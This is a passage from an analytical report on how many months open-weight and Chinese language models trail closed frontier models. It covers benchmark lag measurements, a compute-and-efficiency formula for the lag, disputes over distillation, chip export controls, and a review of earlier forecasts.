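| CAISI | Security benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
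| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long security exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The shortest lag is the developer's own claim, and CAISI disputes it. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. The independent figures run from three and a half to seven months, and the longest is for long tasks, where a model has to follow a plan over many steps. The difference between short and long tasks is larger for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It matched a closed model five months older on AISI's short tasks, but on the long exercise it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in this field. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks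 security skill or because it can't sustain a long task.

AISI's figures also suggest that the lag in this field has shrunk. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and it measured 4 to 7 months for the two newer models. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

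They were careful not to extend the trend. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. Epoch AI's measurement from 16 October 2026, the latest on its list in late November, supports that caution. The best open-weight model on its security index, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier, in mid-April at the latest. That frontier did not yet include GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. By mid-October, almost six months after that release, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5 on the index.

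The models that arrived late were cheaper, however. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI didn't run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so its actual costs may have been different. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the figures were $12.50 and 28 cents, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. (AISI did not look for the cheapest closed model that could do the same tasks, so this is not quite the price of a fixed capability.)

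### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag on the Intelligence Index has fallen steeply. yaroslavvb counts 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model. Their lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was between 2 and 3.5 months for the most recent ones in June 2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a similar trend line to a lag of zero, though not entirely seriously.

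The index may partly explain the fall in the lag. Its current version consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so the models of 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order there is partly noise. When *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the analysis with the ECI, the lag no longer drops sharply at the end. Interconnects objects more generally that a single index combines too many weaknesses and error bars into one number.

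Cloutier and colleagues avoid a single index by dividing the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They ask how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened the era:

- **Early scaling:** Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after roughly 16 months.
- **Reasoning:** an updated R1 from May 2025 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. The original R1 was still 12 points short on these benchmarks, which include knowledge questions as well as mathematics.
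- **Agents:** Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

They conclude that the time halves with each era, but that conclusion rests on only three numbers, and each depends on which model they start from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own agent benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the last era starts from GPT-5.2, the time falls by less than a third in the last step, not by half.

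In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. From July 2024 on, the result is practically the same for Chinese open-weight models alone. Before that, when Meta's Llama models were among the leaders, the Chinese lag was clearly longer.

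Since early 2025, the lag has fallen on one measure, grown on another and hardly changed on the ECI. The safest reading is that open-weight developers caught up much faster with the models of 2024 and 2025 than with GPT-4, and that nobody has shown a clear trend since R1. The choice of benchmark could easily change the correct answer to a forecasting question about 2026 by several months.

### From a data centre to a home computer

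The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, so frontier capability takes longer to reach home computers than to appear in open weights. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Open-weight models in general lag by four to six months, which leaves perhaps half a year when anyone may download a given capability but only companies with powerful enough hardware can run it.

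Benchmarks also overstate the ability of small models most often, as Phi-4's low rating among human voters showed. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on benchmarks, but the lag in actual work is probably longer.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these clocks start when a company releases a closed model, and the company has usually had it for some time by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay for Anthropic's Mythos at 114 days, on the assumption that training ended in mid-February 2026 and that Fable 5 was its public release. To compare what the developers can actually build, one has to correct for the delays on both sides:

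lag in development = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

If releases are four months apart, and developers hold back closed models for 114 days and open ones for, say, one month, the lag in development is almost seven months. Release lags therefore understate the gap in what developers can build, unless open-weight developers hold their models back for just as long. If a company never releases its best model, for reasons of safety or competition, release lags leave that model out entirely. For customers, though, the release lag is the right measure, since they couldn't buy the closed model before its release.

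Release delays don't seem to explain why the lag is shorter than it was for GPT-4. Longer delays for closed models would have made open-weight models appear to catch up faster, but based on these two figures, the delays have become shorter.

Open-weight models also sometimes have two release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer, a rival to the American companies, had the capability some weeks before anyone could download the model.

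## Why followers catch up quickly, and what slows them

Lags of three to ten months are short given how much more the leading companies spend. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A simple formula shows how a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources can still be less than a year behind, and which numbers a forecaster must estimate accurately to predict the lag.

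### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader reaches a new capability by training a model with C calculations, known as its training compute. The follower can afford only C / r. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability g-fold a year, and the follower's own compute grows c-fold a year. After t years the capability takes C / gᵗ calculations, and the follower can afford (C / r) × cᵗ. The follower catches up when the two are equal, which happens when (gc)ᵗ = r. Solving for t gives

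lag = ln r / ln(gc) years

The table uses r = 10. The follower's compute stays constant in the middle column and grows fourfold a year in the last column. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites that growth rate for the largest training runs since 2010.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Lag if c = 1 | Lag if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
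| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

A forecaster who assumes too low a value of g predicts too long a lag. The lag is most sensitive to g when g is low. With constant compute, raising g from 3 to 6 shortens the lag by ten months, while raising it from 16 to 60 shortens it by only three. Ignoring growth in the follower's compute also makes the predicted lag too long. Someone who used g = 3 and c = 1 would have expected followers to need more than two years.

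You can also use the formula to estimate g from the lag. If r = 10 and the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month lag implies that g is 25, and a four-month lag implies that g is 250. A g of 25 is within the range of published estimates, but 250 is higher than almost anyone believes. Followers who are only four months behind therefore probably have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, or get help that the formula doesn't include.

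It treats training as instantaneous, although a large run takes perhaps three months, and it leaves out both the experiments that come before and each company's choice of when to release its model. It also assumes that the follower knows how to get the capability and lacks only the compute.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate of g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, where the test is how well a model predicts the next token. They then fitted an equation for the prediction error L:

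L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. Larger models and more data reduce the error, and the two exponential terms capture how much the error falls over time when N and D stay the same. From a and b, the researchers calculated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall a year.

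People usually round this to 3-fold, the standard figure when R1 appeared. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do afterwards, including the reasoning training that made o1 and R1 good at mathematics. For a benchmark score, g should therefore be higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included later training by measuring capability with benchmarks. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute F:

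C = k × ln F + b

k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb / k). To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that differ in size but not in method. They had only three, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so g = e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

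The weak point is the estimate of k, the yearly factor. Llama 3.1, the newest of the three model families, gives 20, while the older two give 5 and 4. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the researchers followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. They also left out models they knew had been trained on other models' outputs, which makes sense for measuring research progress but excludes one of the main ways followers catch up.

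The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper applies Epoch AI's method for prices to training compute instead of using the equations. For each of a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, it tracks the lowest training compute used to reach that score from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across the scores is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

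The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. A week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Training did not become ten times more efficient in a week, so xAI must have used much more compute than it needed. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, the weighted average falls to 44 and the median stays at 16.

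In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. He added that newer models look more efficient than they are because developers optimize more for benchmarks and because reasoning models shift part of the compute from training to use. One of the post's examples illustrates this shift. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens.

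They disagreed much less about what would happen next. Both predicted the lowest training compute that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release in September 2025. The MIRI author's central guess was a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and Shah's was about 13-fold. Shah also agreed that 3-fold was too low for catching up. (Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so the current scores can't easily settle the question.)

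A g of 10 to 20 therefore seems the most reasonable guess for catching up. With r = 10, the formula gives a lag of nine to twelve months if the follower's compute stays constant, and six to seven and a half months if it grows fourfold a year. Measured lags are about this long on private benchmarks and shorter on public ones.

### Why a known result is easier to reach

When a company shows that something works, its competitors no longer have to wonder whether to try it. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho, who co-wrote both studies above, compares this to the four-minute mile. In one of his examples, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind published the details only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper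 came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard test on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it used roughly half the training compute.

R1 fits this pattern better than it fits a steady fall in training costs. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview. For efficiency gains and growing compute alone to close a tenfold gap in that time, their combined yearly growth factor, gc, would have to be about 640.

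Almost all of o1's estimated compute went into its presumed base model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. DeepSeek had about eight months from that release to match o1, and a tenfold gap over eight months implies that gc was about 32, which is unremarkable. o1 added reasoning training, which was cheap once a company knew that it worked. A forecaster who treated o1 as the product of a huge new investment would have expected DeepSeek to take much longer.

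Followers don't always improve faster than the leader, though. Extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, and the leader would then depend on better methods as much as followers do. A follower can also copy only what someone has already done, so copying doesn't help it overtake the leader.

### How capabilities can spread while the leader stays ahead

Falling training costs help the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance takes less money to reach, from a performance effect, where a given amount of money buys better performance. They describe three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor reaches a given capability first, then the company, then the individual or small group. By then,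 the large investor and the company have reached more advanced capabilities.

Suppose training becomes ten times cheaper each year, and a large investor, a company and an individual spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a model. A capability that costs $1 billion today will be within the company's budget in one year and the individual's in three. But in a year, the investor's $1 billion will buy a model that would cost $10 billion today, so the company will still have a tenth of the investor's compute and be a year behind.

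An open-weight model can match today's best closed model within months, even though the best closed model at any given time is still well ahead of the best open-weight one. A forecaster who expects American companies to stay ahead because they have far more chips may be right about that, but still expect a particular score to become widely available much later than it does.

Pilz and colleagues also describe what changes the size of the gap. It shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further improvement and others catch up completely. Benchmarks have the same kind of ceiling, so a follower can appear to have caught up only because the test has no harder questions. The gap grows when the leader increases its spending faster than everyone else. GPT-3 cost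 OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

### Papers, people and base models

Ho asks in *Keeping up with the GPTs* whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. A new method helps them do so only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Published methods often don't, because the leaders can use them too. For example, DeepSeek published GRPO, and OpenAI can use it as easily as Alibaba can. But even a method that everyone adopts shortens the lag in reaching a fixed capability, because it raises g.

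Leading companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that such knowledge spread mainly through employees who changed companies. But employees also move to the leaders, which pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

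Open-weight base models help followers more clearly, because a company that downloads one avoids the cost of training a base model, which was about 95% of R1's training cost. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem relays the view that the Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap with further training. This claim is second-hand, and several of those companies also train their own base models. The saving has probably shrunk, since developers now spend more on reinforcement learning.

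Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. If so, a follower that can obtain good data, for example from a better model, can get part of the benefit without discovering anything.

### What distillation can save

In the original form of distillation, a smaller model learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only text, so a rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can also have the closed model grade answers, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

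Distillation can work with a fairly small amount of text. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to turn Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models come to about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a base model is trained on. Ho estimates that this distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude more on mathematics. The difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others.

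Ho's broader evidence is weaker. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's smaller models do almost as well as the large ones OpenAI presumably distilled them from, though they recall fewer facts. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

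If distillation cuts the compute needed d-fold, the lag becomes ln(r / d) / ln(gc). With r = 10, c = 4 and g = 6, the estimate that leaves out distilled models, a threefold saving (used only as an illustration) shortens the lag from about nine months to four and a half. Combining d with MIRI's figures would count distillation twice, because their data include distilled models.

### The accusations

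OpenAI began raising the matter privately with American officials soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and said publicly that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). It also wrote that Chinese companies had moved from copying written-out reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine generated data, filtering and a form of reinforcement learning (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

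Anthropic published more detail eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its ban on use in China. Ho uses a guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a rough idea of how much text each company could have collected:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
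|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half of the 4 billion tokens in its own distillation set, so it could hardly have been a large part of the training data for a new model. Grades and reasoning on hard problems can, however, be more useful than their volume suggests. MiniMax's total is more than thirty times the size of that set. Anthropic reports that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The totals cover only traffic to Claude from accounts that Anthropic caught.

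In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

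After several American agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate against any sanctions. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but accuses rivals of breaking its terms of service and using false accounts. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies face similar accusations over the books, articles and other work they used to train their models.

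Some independent researchers doubt particular claims. When American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 in this way, experts interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. Outsiders can compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this analysis, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

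The evidence for distillation is weak in the case of R1 in particular. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April 2026, said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. But R1-Zero had already learned most of R1's reasoning by trial and error, and DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI kept it hidden. The OpenAI answers in V3's training text may well have helped, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much.

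Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves in general. Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no figure for the time or compute saved. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without the copied outputs. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports controls on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress isn't evidence against those controls if much of it was copied.

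### Chips, experiments and secrecy

American chip export controls tend to raise r and lower c, while American companies build data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's only twofold (c = 2). If r starts at 10, it reaches 40 after two years. With g = 6, the lag grows from 11 months to 18, even though the follower keeps improving quickly.

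Ho thinks the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the Chinese lag hadn't either. He expects little narrowing over the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. However, Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services, and China may eventually make enough of its own. One observer told the German broadcaster DW that the controls had forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient", but their American rivals can also adopt the resulting methods once they are published.

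A single release can easily give a misleading impression of the effect. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. This doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because his estimate was about cyber capabilities. AISI measured lags of four to seven months in that area on its own tests.

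A shortage of chips also limits research. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions. Ho thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, came up with so many of the important ideas. A company with few chips also has to divide them between research and paying customers.

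Leading companies can slow followers by selling their best models only to selected customers or keeping them for their own researchers, which leaves rivals nothing to distil. They can also use these models to speed up their own research. Ho considers that benefit modest so far but expects it to grow. The leaders could then pull ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Overall, Ho thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough like reasoning models could prove him wrong. But he is referring to matching the leaders' newest models, and such developers can still use distillation and copying to reach a fixed level of performance within months.

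Open-weight models also depend on companies choosing to publish the weights, and companies change their minds about this. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after R1's success. Alibaba has released most of its models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed. If DeepSeek and Moonshot also kept their best models closed, the open-weight lag would grow at once, but the Chinese lag would not change.

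## What forecasters said before DeepSeek-R1

Well before January 2025, people were forecasting how soon Chinese and open-weight models would catch up. Judging their foresight requires a probability recorded before anyone knew the answer, and many records lack one. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable …* (2023) closed at a 99% chance that people could download a model as good as GPT-4 before 2025, but it closed on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, when forecasters could already get the answer from the news.

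### A Chinese model in the top three

The most informative forecast comes from a platform run by RAND, an American research organisation. On 7 October 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by …* (2024) asked whether a Chinese organisation's model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, within 12 months. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters or most of its language-model work in mainland China, or if mainland owners held at least half of it. The model could be open or closed and could have any price.

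The crowd gave this a 28% chance at the end of October and 24% on 22 November, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). The forecast was 30% when the question closed, with 88 forecasters. R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025, so the answer was Yes.

Third place on this leaderboard is less exclusive than it sounds. Arena turns its visitors' votes into a score for each model, with a margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their range is above the top of its own. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the table from 12 June 2025, starts like this:

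| Developer | Score | Range | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1478 | 1471–1484 | 1 |
| Google | 1446 | 1439–1452 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1425 | 1420–1429 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1423 | 1419–1427 | 3 |
| Google | 1420 | 1415–1425 | 3 |
| xAI | 1417 | 1413–1421 | 3 |

Under RAND's rule, the model with the sixth-highest score would have counted as top three, and one day in the top three was enough to qualify. Global Times reported in February 2025 that R1 tied for its rank with a version of ChatGPT-4o. By June, no Chinese model was among the top six, so anyone who had doubted that a Chinese company would keep its place was right.

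A Yes on a 24% forecast proves little by itself, but the timing makes it more surprising. If the forecasters thought the event equally likely at any time of the year, their 24% implies a chance of only 1 − 0.76^(62/365), or about 5%, that it would happen in the 62 days to 23 January. (Nobody asked them for that number, and they may have expected more releases in some months than in others.)

The closing forecast of 30% is a poor guide to what people thought once R1 was out. Forecasts on the platform expired after about a month, so the figure probably still included some from before the release. Forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the crowd's figure doesn't show. In November, when the consensus was 24%, at least one participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative forecast 4%.

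### Other bets on the leaderboard

A similar question had resolved Yes earlier in 2024. Kalshi's *Chinese LLM ranked in the top ten in 2024?* (2024), a real-money prediction market, opened on 10 February and closed six days later because Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had made the top ten. Traders had put only about $2,000 into it, so its price would have meant little, but the result showed that Chinese developers were already fairly close to the leading ones.

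Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money and prices serve as probabilities, were about as doubtful as RAND's forecasters. The market *Will China be competitive in the LLM race compared to OpenAI, Anthropic …* stood at 29% on 20 September 2024. It would resolve Yes if a Chinese model tied or beat the leading model from "OpenAI, Anthropic, or Google" by the end of the year. One trader asked whether beating only Google's model would count, and the 29% is hard to score without an answer.

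The traders' reasons are more useful than the price. Doubters pointed out that OpenAI and Google had bigger models on the way and that the United States could restrict the supply of chips further. Others replied that Chinese companies had already built strong models with only H800 chips. One argued that Alibaba, which had a good model with 72 billion parameters, only had to split a larger model into experts to match the best American ones with about the same amount of computing. A few months later, DeepSeek rather than Alibaba did this, with V3.

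Two other forecasts were about which organisation would rank first, and R1 didn't contradict either. In December 2024, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of …* (2024) gave OpenAI a 51.5% chance and Google a 26% chance of ranking first the following May. All organisations not on its list, including every Chinese one, shared about 11%. On 3 January 2025, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave "Other" a 2% chance of ranking first at the end of that month. Mousterou (2025) called those odds biased towards the American giants and named DeepSeek among the probable future leaders. But R1 came third, so a forecaster who expected that result could still have given "Other" 2%.

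### The price of GPT-4

In June 2023, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would cut the price of the GPT-4 API by at least two-thirds before 2024, from $30 per million input tokens to $10 or less (*Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API by at least …*, 2023). The 31 forecasters put the probability at 43%. On 6 November, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at $10, which just met the threshold, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes the same day. That resolution depended on counting GPT-4 Turbo as GPT-4.

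A 43% forecast means the crowd thought a cut of that size almost as likely as not. A threefold fall between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of that year works out to about fourfold a year, so these forecasters evidently did not assume that prices would fall slowly. OpenAI's average price at first fell somewhat faster, by nearly fivefold a year. According to *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, it went from $36 per million tokens at GPT-4's release to $4 for GPT-4o 17 months later, with input making up 80% of the tokens.

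A smaller group expected an even faster fall. In Metaculus' *How much will 1K GPT-4 API tokens cost in January 2025?*, seven forecasters gave a 52% chance that the price would be below $1 per million tokens and a 25% chance that it would be above about $15. Their median was too low if the question meant OpenAI's own price, since GPT-4o cost about $4, but right if it meant the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, since Gemini 1.5 Flash had matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond for 13 cents in May 2024.

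Seven people is a small sample, and neither question covered the lowest price at which any company would sell a given capability. That price fell much faster than OpenAI's. Forecasters could therefore have predicted OpenAI's prices well and still been unprepared for a rival that charged a twenty-seventh of o1's price.

### A frontier laboratory in China

Not all 2023 forecasts about China were sceptical. In *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), Metaculus forecasters put the probability of Yes at 83%, with the middle half of their forecasts between 72% and 90%. The answer was Yes by 28 May 2024, a year after the question opened and 19 months before its deadline.

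"Frontier lab" had a narrow meaning in these questions. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing …*, which copies a related Metaculus question, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023, and Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as companies that would join them with about ten times more training compute. So a company apparently qualified by training a large enough model, regardless of the model's quality.

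A related question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023), stood at 85% and resolved Yes after only four months. The crowd expected China and other non-democracies to join the leading group in training compute, and they did so early. A forecaster could agree with that prediction and still doubt that a Chinese model would be among the best three, since a large training run doesn't guarantee a good model.

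Forecasts about quality were less confident, and their outcomes are harder to interpret. Lawrence (2023) asked when a Chinese model would beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance …*. The crowd's last median forecast was 26 May 2025. R1 had scored 90.8 that January, against the 86.4 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, so the median looks at least four months too late.

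However, Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, so it didn't count for or against any forecaster. This may be because GPT-4's and R1's scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 "few-shot", which means the model saw a few solved examples before each question, but DeepSeek didn't test R1 that way.

In Manifold's *China will make a LLM approximately as good or better than GPT4 …* (2023), a trader bought Yes at 68%, betting that this would happen before 2025. But OpenAI kept improving GPT-4, and traders could not agree on which version counted. One of them thought that Yi-Large, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was already much better than the March 2023 version.

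### Open-weight models

People can disagree about whether a forecast event has happened. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance than …* lists a related market on whether an open model would match GPT-4 by the end of 2024. In January 2025, half a year after Llama 3.1 405B was released, that market still stood at only 83%. Most of the remaining doubt must have been about how the market's creator would judge the result. An 83% or a 15% on such a question therefore combines a forecast about technology with a guess about the creator's judgment.

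The same problem affects what looks like the worst miss of the period. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1 of …* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked about several years separately. According to Metaculus' copy of the question, the forecast for 1 January 2025 was apparently 15% on 27 December 2024. Metaculus later resolved the question for that year as Yes.

With five days left, nearly all forecasters must have been judging whether an existing open model was good enough to count as "frontier", rather than predicting research progress. Some forecasts were probably out of date, because DeepSeek had published V3 only the day before. R1 can't explain the Yes, because it came out almost three weeks after the date in question.

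In the longer-range forecasts in that group, the chance of a frontier open-source model was 25% for January 2026 and 30% for January 2028. These forecasters evidently expected open models to stay behind the frontier for years. Metaculus annulled the 2026 question, so there is no official answer to check the 25% against.

A few people asked about o1 specifically. In Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat …*, traders bet on whether a model with weights that companies could use commercially would beat o1-preview by 31 March 2025. At first, a higher score on any two well-known benchmarks was enough. Traders objected that Llama 405B already scored higher on two. The market's creator then limited it to benchmarks on which o1-preview was ahead and changed the target from o1 to o1-preview, which annoyed people who had already bet on the harder version.

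R1 met the final version of these conditions more than two months before the deadline, since it roughly matched even the full o1 in competition mathematics and programming contests. A similar market with a deadline two quarters later, Manifold's *By the end of Q3 2025 will an open source model beat …*, stood at 76% in September 2024, days after o1-preview's release. That was a good forecast, but it carries little weight because no more than three people had traded in the market.

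In October 2024, the annual State of AI report also predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass o1. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* repeats the prediction. R1 came close to fulfilling it within about three months of the report.

### How long experts thought the lag would be

Most experts who estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones gave long estimates. In 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a forecasting question, later copied to Manifold, about whether open models would fall further behind. In its background section, he estimated the lag at about 24 months and said it had been fairly steady since GPT-2, citing Llama 3 405B's lag behind GPT-4 as the latest example.

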